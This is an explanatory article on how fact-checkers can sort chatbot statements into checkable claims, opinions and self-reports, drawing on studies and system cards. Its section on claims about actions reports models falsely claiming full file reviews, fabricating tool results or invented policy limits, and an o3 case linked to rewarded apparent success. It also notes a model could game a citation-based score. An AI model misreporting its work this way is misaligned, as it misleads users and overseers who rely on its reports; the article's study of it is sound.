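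Speech recognition adds errors before the sorting begins. When Chun and colleagues trained classifiers on TRILOGUE, the F1 for check-worthy turns fell from 93.2% on the original scripts to 92.7% on automatic transcripts in English, and from 92.0% to 85.6% in Kazakh. In one Kazakh recording, the software replaced most of a speaker's remark with the word for "very", repeated 13 times, and even a perfect sorting step couldn't recover a factual claim that was lost this way.

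Recordings also preserve tone of voice, which might help distinguish sincere claims from sarcastic ones, but the evidence so far is weak. On MAD2, models that combined audio with transcripts had no statistically reliable advantage over models that used transcripts alone. However, that test measured verdicts rather than the choice of what to check, and its synthetic voices may lack the cues that real speakers give.

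Because language models wrote all these conversations, the results may not carry over to real ones. Each conversation in MAD and MAD2 was built around a single claim, and those in MAD2 last 36 seconds on average. The model that wrote MAD2's scripts didn't receive the verdicts, but it may have identified some false claims and written more objections to them. A classifier could then use the objections to label claims as false without assessing the facts. Chun, Zhang and Lee warn that patterns in the generated dialogue may be linked to the true-or-false labels.

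Personal remarks are the hardest part to imitate. For TRILOGUE, about 40 people recorded conversations in Russian and Kazakh, but they read assigned scripts and didn't speak about their own lives or views. A language model wrote any delight or annoyance they express, to make a news article sound like a podcast.

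## What a chatbot says about itself

Most triage rules exclude personal remarks from fact-checking. For example, the rule that Gupta and colleagues wrote for DialFact treats "I haven't been but want to!" as uncheckable. The rule works less well when the speaker is a chatbot. Software doesn't travel, so "I haven't been" is trivially true and "I went last summer" would be false. DialFact's rule would skip both answers, and VISTA would label both "out of scope".

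A fact-checker can do better by sorting a chatbot's statements about itself according to the evidence that bears on them.

| Kind of statement | Example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experience | I went to Galway last summer | A description of what the system is |
| Report of an action or ability | I checked the bus timetable | Logs, records of tool use, settings |
| Report of a feeling or preference | I love the west of Ireland | No accepted public test |

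One short answer can contain two of these. "I haven't been" depends on what the system is, while "want to" reports a wish.

Anyone can find out that a chatbot is software, but usually only the company running it, and sometimes the user, can see the record of a particular search. The company may therefore be able to check a chatbot's claim about something it did when an outsider can't.

### Invented experiences

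Early chatbots claimed experiences they had never had because they learned to talk from human conversations. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how much of this kind of dialogue a machine could truthfully say. They took about 100 two-line exchanges from each of nine sources, including datasets used to train chatbots and replies from chatbots. Online workers imagined that a machine called "R" had spoken the second line, and rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully say it. Some workers pictured a humanoid robot of the future, and others pictured a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker. A line counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

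| Source of the lines | Share rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Sentences describing invented characters (PersonaChat) | About half |
| Replies from the chatbot Blender | About a third |
| Casual chat between crowdworkers | About 30% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | About 14% |
| Bookings and enquiries (MultiWOZ) | Almost none |

Even when told it was an AI, GPT-3 sometimes gave replies that were impossible for a machine. Gros and colleagues gave it a prompt that introduced it as an AI assistant, then 40 lines chosen because earlier replies to them had received low ratings. About 17% of the largest version's replies were still impossible for a machine. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

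The ratings reflect what people believe about machines, and they are noisy. Each question had 4.3 answers on average, and fewer than half of the survey responses passed the quality checks. Gros and colleagues also read 215 explanations from people who had given a low rating. Eighty explanations were unclear. The most common clear reason, given in 25 explanations, was that a machine can't have feelings or preferences. The shares in the table therefore mix two kinds of statement. "That movie made me cry" is false of a system without eyes, whatever one thinks about machine feelings, but a description of the system can't settle whether "I love that movie" is false.

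A fact-checker needs a short description of the speaker, not a vote, to identify invented experiences, because the same sentence can be true of one machine and false of another. For example, a delivery robot might truthfully say that it has been to Galway, but a text-only chatbot could not.

### Claims about actions and abilities

Many chatbots can now search the web, open files and run programs, and they report on this work in the first person. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites the investigation among the evidence that models claim to have taken actions they never took. It also reports that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to training that rewarded attempts for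 looking successful.

Smyth and colleagues then measured how often newer models do this. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files together were short enough for every model to process at once, and the prompts asked the models to describe how they did the review. The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the model had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if the model had seen a single line unique to it.

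Even so, the models left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Another language model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews. The table gives the results for three of the models and for all 12.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
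| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two columns "misleading", and these account for 80% of the incomplete reviews. A fact-checker that works claim by claim could catch only the last column, because a report that doesn't mention the gap contains no false claim to extract. It would find false claims of a full review in 36 of Claude Opus 5's reports and only 8 of Grok-4.6's, although Grok-4.6 produced more misleading reports overall. To catch the omissions, a checker has to work out from the record what the report should have mentioned.

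Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. A user who trusted the false claim would have no reason to check the files again.

These rates would probably be lower for everyday requests. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

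A model may also invent what a tool returned. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items that required the model to use a tool, which always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model stated a value that the result could not support, or declined and cited a made-up policy or limit on its abilities. This never happened when the tool reported an error, seemingly because a plain error message gives the model something true to report. The rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned an empty, stale or corrupted value.

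When a chatbot makes up a limit on itself, such as "I'm not allowed to show you that record," it is making a factual claim about how someone set up the system, and anyone with access to the settings can check it. JSFactCheckBench and VISTA would both set such claims aside as uncheckable, which makes sense if the only evidence is a document or a web page.

Some false reports come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates of fabricated tool use from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, counting only runs that had gone wrong in a particular way. In 462 of the 469 such runs it examined closely, all by commercial models that used no tool, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before carrying out the request, so the answer gave a result the model had only predicted.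 The user still receives a false report, but a developer would fix this kind by changing the software.

Better instructions can also reduce invented details. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that, on blocked tasks, the share of responses with invented details fell from 28.3% to 0.8% when a policy required models to report their evidence in a structured form. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the improvement did not come just from models saying less.

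OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. A fact-checker would have to compare such a confession with the logs, as with any other first-person report of an action.

### Reports of feelings

No log can show whether a chatbot loves the west of Ireland. Antici and colleagues could argue that human authors are the best source on their own emotions. But a language model is trained on many human descriptions of emotion, so it could produce "I love it" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to love. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare a model's statements about itself with what happens inside it.

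Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by planting something for the model to report. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it responds to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern for that concept.
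2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while it reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before naming the concept, and names the right one.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. These results are good evidence that some of its reports depended on its internal state. Fact-checkers don't have this kind of evidence when a chatbot makes an ordinary statement like "I love it".

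This result supports very little of what the model said, though. Opus 4.1 described some injected thoughts as "overly intense", and some answers claimed an emotional reaction to the injection. Lindsey notes that these details may be made up, and that the experiment verifies only that the model noticed something and named it. The method also depends on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

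Other tests show how much the results depend on the question and the scoring. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when a model was simply asked whether a concept had been injected, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The scoring instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) list "I do not have thoughts or mental states" among the answers that don't count as detecting an injection. This is reasonable in a test of detection, but the statement may be true, and a success rate doesn't show whether it is.

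Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied something closer to an everyday report of feeling. They had eight small and medium-sized open models hold 100 conversations each, and after every reply they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with the result of a probe, which measures how far the model's activations point in a direction associated with that state. To find the direction for happiness, for instance, they told the model to respond in a happy way and then in a sad way, and compared the activations.

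The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores fell. Where a rating rose and fell with the probe score taken before the question, the score explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 14% for scores taken just after the question. Asking the question changed the probe scores, and asking about the length of the previous reply changed them just as much. In most cases, a rating was also more closely related to the probe for some other state than to the probe for its own.

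Any mismatch between the ratings and the probes could be the fault of the probes. Martorell and Bianchi built them from responses written on request, so a probe for happiness may measure a cheerful tone rather than anything like a feeling. When they pushed a model's activations in the happy direction, another model rated its replies as happier, but this could also happen if the probe measured only tone. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, and larger models might do better, although the match did not improve with size within the range they tested.

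Both experiments required access to the model's internals, and neither tested whether a model's statement that it loves something is true. For now, a fact-checker should give no verdict on such a statement.

### What developers tell their models to say

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules affect how much a model's statement of feeling is worth as evidence. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and writes that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company also writes that encouraging Claude to embrace some human-like qualities may be desirable. A warm remark from Claude may therefore reflect what Anthropic encouraged, whatever else it reflects.

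Lindsey also points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a language model because its developers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself. So a self-description that matches the developer's documents is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The documents can still confirm a plain claim such as "I am an AI", however the model came to make it.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Spec a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the rule on honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. "Does" clearly covers reports of actions, so a model that claims to have read a file it never opened breaks the rule. The summary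 doesn't mention feelings, but one could argue that "uncertain" covers them, because a model that flatly states or denies a feeling may claim more than anyone knows.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too easy, so they teach little about difficult cases.

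Rules about honesty also have to allow for pretending. A user may ask a chatbot to play an innkeeper in Galway or to argue that Dublin is the lovelier city. Anthropic calls statements made this way "performative assertions". A sincere assertion, by contrast, is one the speaker puts forward as true. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists playing devil's advocate or another character among the situations where he thinks a speaker may say false things.

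A fact-checker can't tell role-play from an invented experience by reading the reply alone. "I've poured pints here for forty years" is harmless if the user asked the chatbot to play an innkeeper, but it is an invented experience if a travel assistant says it to recommend a pub. The triage step therefore needs to see what the user asked for.

Some factual claims are worth checking even when a chatbot is playing a character. If the innkeeper wrongly says that the Cliffs of Moher are in County Kerry, a user planning a real trip may believe it. A checker that follows VeriScore's instruction to leave out stories would probably miss this error. A more careful rule would be to ignore claims about the innkeeper's life but check claims about real places.

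### "I believe that X"

When a chatbot says "I believe the Cliffs of Moher are in County Kerry", it reports a belief and also makes a claim about the world, like "I think Jones lied" in the *Milkovich* ruling. Most users will take it as a hesitant answer about the cliffs, so a fact-checker should check where they are. If the chatbot says "You believe the cliffs are in County Kerry", the claim is about the user. The fact-checker can confirm this from the conversation, and the location of the cliffs is irrelevant.

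Language models often confuse whether a statement is true with whether the speaker believes it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models on 1,000 statements, half of them false. Each prompt had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and offered the answers yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. They repeated the test with 18 verbs and phrases, such as "suppose", "vaguely remember" and "seriously doubt".

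With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points for "vaguely remember". It reversed for "seriously doubt", where the models were right 14 points more often when X was false. Both results make sense if the models were assessing whether X was true. A model that classifies X as true will tend to answer that the user does not doubt it.

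To see how the models reached their answers, Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort a sample of the models' written reasoning. In about 43% of the sample, the models mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, the answers they reached this way were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The researchers then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the average accuracy on false statements.

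| Wording | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Telling the models not to fact-check raised their scores with every wording, so they could often answer the question about belief once they stopped answering the question about X. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The right answer was always yes, so an instruction that only made the models more likely to say yes would also have raised the scores.

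Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a separate experiment by reducing a model's attention to X while it answered. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether X was true, where the right answer was no, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. A general tendency to say yes would have lowered the second score much more. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models or longer conversations.

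A fact-checking pipeline that uses a language model could mistake a user's claim for the chatbot's. Suppose a user says that the cliffs are in County Kerry, and the chatbot replies, "You said they're in Kerry, but they're in Clare." A model that checks every location it finds might mark "they're in Kerry" as refuted and count the user's error against the chatbot. The extraction step should keep the words "you said" attached to the claim.

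The verb also affects which evidence is relevant. "I seriously doubt that the cliffs are in Kerry" suggests that they are somewhere else, so a checker that drops the opening words would test the opposite of what the chatbot meant. When a chatbot says "I read online that the cliffs are in Kerry", it makes two claims. A checker can use a map to find where the cliffs are, but needs the record of the chatbot's searches to tell whether it read this during the conversation.

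## Sorting claims in products and large studies

A researcher who tests a method on a few hundred sentences can read them all and notice a mishandled opinion. When software checks thousands of replies, hardly anyone reads the results one by one. Users of a product see highlighted text and readers of a large study see a percentage, so both can miss mistakes in how claims were separated from opinions.

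### Gemini's double-check

Google gave its chatbot Gemini a "double-check" button, which compared a reply with Google search results and highlighted some of the statements in colour. Google explained the colours on a help page in 2024 as follows:

| Display | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | The search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
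| No highlight | There is too little information to evaluate the statement, or it isn't meant to convey a fact |

The last row combines two categories that VISTA keeps apart. In the earlier reply about a week in Ireland, "I love the west of Ireland" and "Pack a good raincoat" should stay plain because neither is meant as a fact. A claim that a harbour pub opened in 1911 might also stay plain if the search found too little to check it against. The user would see three plain sentences and couldn't tell which was an unconfirmed factual claim. Double-check also skipped tables, so a table of bus times would have stayed plain too.

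Users can easily mistake unhighlighted text for approved text. If orange marks a problem, a sentence without orange seems to have none. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a design example, reports that the last message shown during the process was "Check completed", which suggests that the software had checked the whole reply. A pop-up explained the colours, but only to users who read it. On a safety page, Google described the feature more simply, as a way to view which statements the web corroborates or contradicts, which leaves out the sentences the software skipped. A short label such as "opinion, not checked" would have avoided the confusion.

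It is unclear whether the feature still exists. *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a user's video from May, describes how to find it in a menu below the reply. By October, the help page at the old address had become Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which doesn't mention double-checking. Google may have withdrawn the feature or only stopped documenting it there. The new page describes links to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", and some replies have none. The links don't show whether the content supports the reply, so users have to work that out for each sentence.

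### Google Cloud's grounding check

Google also sells a checking service to companies that build their own chatbots. A developer sends it a reply and up to 200 reference texts, and the service reports how well the texts support the reply. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* calls these texts "facts", but the service checks only whether the reply agrees with them. If a reference text wrongly puts the Cliffs of Moher in County Kerry, a reply that repeats the error will pass.

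Google Cloud's service treats each sentence as one claim and returns a yes-or-no field for it called "grounding check required". Google Cloud gives "Here is what I found." as an example of a sentence that needs no check. According to *Method*, its technical reference for developers, the service does not check such sentences or return citations for them.

The service also gives the whole reply a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of claims that the texts support. Two of Google Cloud's examples, each with two sentences, suggest that skipped sentences don't count towards the score.

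| First sentence | Second sentence | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Here is what I found. | Titanic was directed by James Cameron. | 0.99 |
| Titanic was directed by James Cameron. | It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet | 0.54 |

If the opening pleasantry had counted as an unsupported claim, the first reply would presumably have scored about as low as the second.

The pleasantry and the false sentence about Brad Pitt both come back without a citation, and only the yes-or-no field distinguishes them. If a developer displays the citations but ignores that field, the chatbot will show users both sentences in the same way.

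Mixed sentences are a bigger problem, because the service marks a sentence as supported only if all of it is. The sentence saying that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in the film gets no citation, because Pitt wasn't in it. By the same rule, "The Cliffs of Moher are in County Clare, and the view is breathtaking" could fail because the reference texts don't mention the view. Google Cloud's only example of a sentence to skip is the pleasantry, so developers would have to test how the service handles opinions and advice.

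### Error rates in system cards

When AI companies release a major new model, they publish a system card, a document that reports how the model did in safety tests. Most cards include a test of factual accuracy, and some of these tests use real conversations.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had a language model with web access extract claims from ChatGPT replies and look for factual errors. An OpenAI chart gives three figures for each model.

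| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps identify models that lower their error rate by making very few claims. GPT-5's main version made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but also about one fewer correct claim per reply.

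OpenAI also had people judge the claims that the grading model had extracted, and their verdicts matched the model's 75% of the time. In OpenAI's view, the model was right more often than the people when they disagreed. This comparison tests the model's verdicts but not its triage, because people who see only the extracted claims can't notice any it missed.

The definition of a claim affects the first two columns differently. The thinking version of GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per reply, of which about 0.34 were wrong. If a looser definition also counted seven obviously true statements in each reply, such as "Ireland is a country", the share of incorrect claims would fall from 4.5% to about 2.3%, even though the replies were the same. The share of replies with a major error would stay at 4.8%.

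According to the online magazine Aigazine, the later card for GPT-5.2 reported that about 1.1% of the older GPT-5 thinking model's claims were incorrect and that 7.3% of its replies contained a major error. The first figure is much lower than in the 2025 chart, and the second is higher. A grader that counted more easy claims could produce this pattern, but so could a different set of conversations. Readers can compare models within one card, but differences between cards may reflect a change in the test.

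OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It reports how often the new model's reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

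The second measure hardly needs triage because a user has already picked out the claim to check. It is robust for that reason, but it covers only errors that users noticed. The first measure depends on triage, and if the grader mistakes one piece of advice for a false claim, the whole reply counts as an error. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't explain how the grader finds claims or what it does with opinions and advice.

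OpenAI separately tests what a model says about its own work, in the card's section on alignment. In one test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which concern the material given to the model, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of that model's card.

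### Counting claims in political arguments

Political persuasion is a hard case for triage because arguments mix statistics with value judgements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked with chatbots that tried to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues.

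There were too many conversations to check by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to pick out 466,769 checkable claims and rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100 using web search. The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for accuracy. On a sample, the models' counts and ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

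Chatbots that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions tested. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic instruction to persuade. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy may fall because a chatbot that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of ones it can state reliably. These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

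All these results depend on what counts as a claim. A strong correlation with human fact-checkers shows that the software and the people largely agreed on which conversations contained more claims. They may have drawn the line between claims and opinions in different places, because software that counted twice as many claims as the people did in every conversation would still correlate perfectly with their counts.

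The definition could change the findings. Suppose two chatbots each make 20 statements. The first makes 5 precise claims and 15 vague ones, such as "many families are struggling". The second, which was told to use facts, makes 15 precise claims and 5 vague ones. For both chatbots, 80% of the precise claims are true, and the rating model accepts every vague one.

| Definition | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
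|---|---|---|
| Strict: only precise claims count | 5 claims, 80% accurate | 15 claims, 80% accurate |
| Loose: vague claims count too | 20 claims, 95% accurate | 20 claims, 85% accurate |

The choice of definition alone can hide a difference in how many claims two chatbots make and create an apparent difference in their accuracy. The second chatbot makes three times as many claims as the first under the strict definition and is just as accurate. Under the loose definition, it makes no more claims than the first and seems less accurate.

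Hackenburg and colleagues used the same software for every conversation, which prevents some of these problems. But this doesn't help if the software's mistakes vary with the style of argument, and a chatbot told to use facts writes in a different style. A change of definition probably wouldn't explain all of a fall as large as 16 percentage points. Recounting the claims in a sample of the same conversations under a strict and a loose definition would show how much it explains.

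### Asking the model to cite its claims

Software can avoid much of this sorting if the chatbot marks its own factual claims. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested this idea with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims. In the legal conversations, for example, every sentence that relied on a legal authority or an outside factual source had to end with a citation.

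The checking works in steps, except for programming, where a grader judges each reply as a whole:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation. It skips sources that the reply only lists, as well as hedging and expressions of uncertainty.
2. The software takes up to five of these claims from each reply and searches the web for the cited sources. It can open full web pages and PDF files.
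3. A judging model decides whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

An opinion such as "this is a fascinating area of law" normally has no citation, so it is left out without anyone having to define what counts as an opinion. The checker can also use a claim's citation to find its source. To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. SAFE, which reads only short extracts from search results, agreed with the students on 81.8% of decisions about support.

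Hallucination rates were high even for the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, at 30.2% on average, compared with 60.0% without it. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

These rates measure both whether a model's statements are true and how well it cites sources. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited page doesn't contain it. On the research questions, 7.0% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a wrong or missing source, but 29.5% went beyond what the source supported. Checking only whether the claims were true could give a lower figure.

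The main weakness is that factual claims without citations are not checked. Suppose a reply makes ten factual claims and cites sources for six. One of the six cited claims is false, and so are all four uncited ones. The hallucination rate would be one in six, or 17%, although half of the claims are false. A model could therefore improve its score by citing sources only for the claims it is most likely to get right. A false claim that begins with "I believe" might also be missed, since the extraction step skips hedging.

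Fan and colleagues check a fixed number of claims per reply so that a model gains little by writing shorter, less informative answers. But they draw that sample from the cited claims, so it excludes any claims the model left uncited. The number of cited claims also varies with the model's settings. In the legal conversations, GPT-5.2 supplied 1,267 claims to check with reasoning turned off and 1,477 at the highest setting, out of a possible 1,500. The model may have fallen short because it made fewer claims or because it left more of them uncited.

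In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checking organisations had debunked, then compared the answers with their cited sources. They handled missing citations differently, pairing each uncited passage with every source cited in the conversation. This keeps uncited facts in the check but also uncited opinions, so the checker again needs a separate step to tell them apart.
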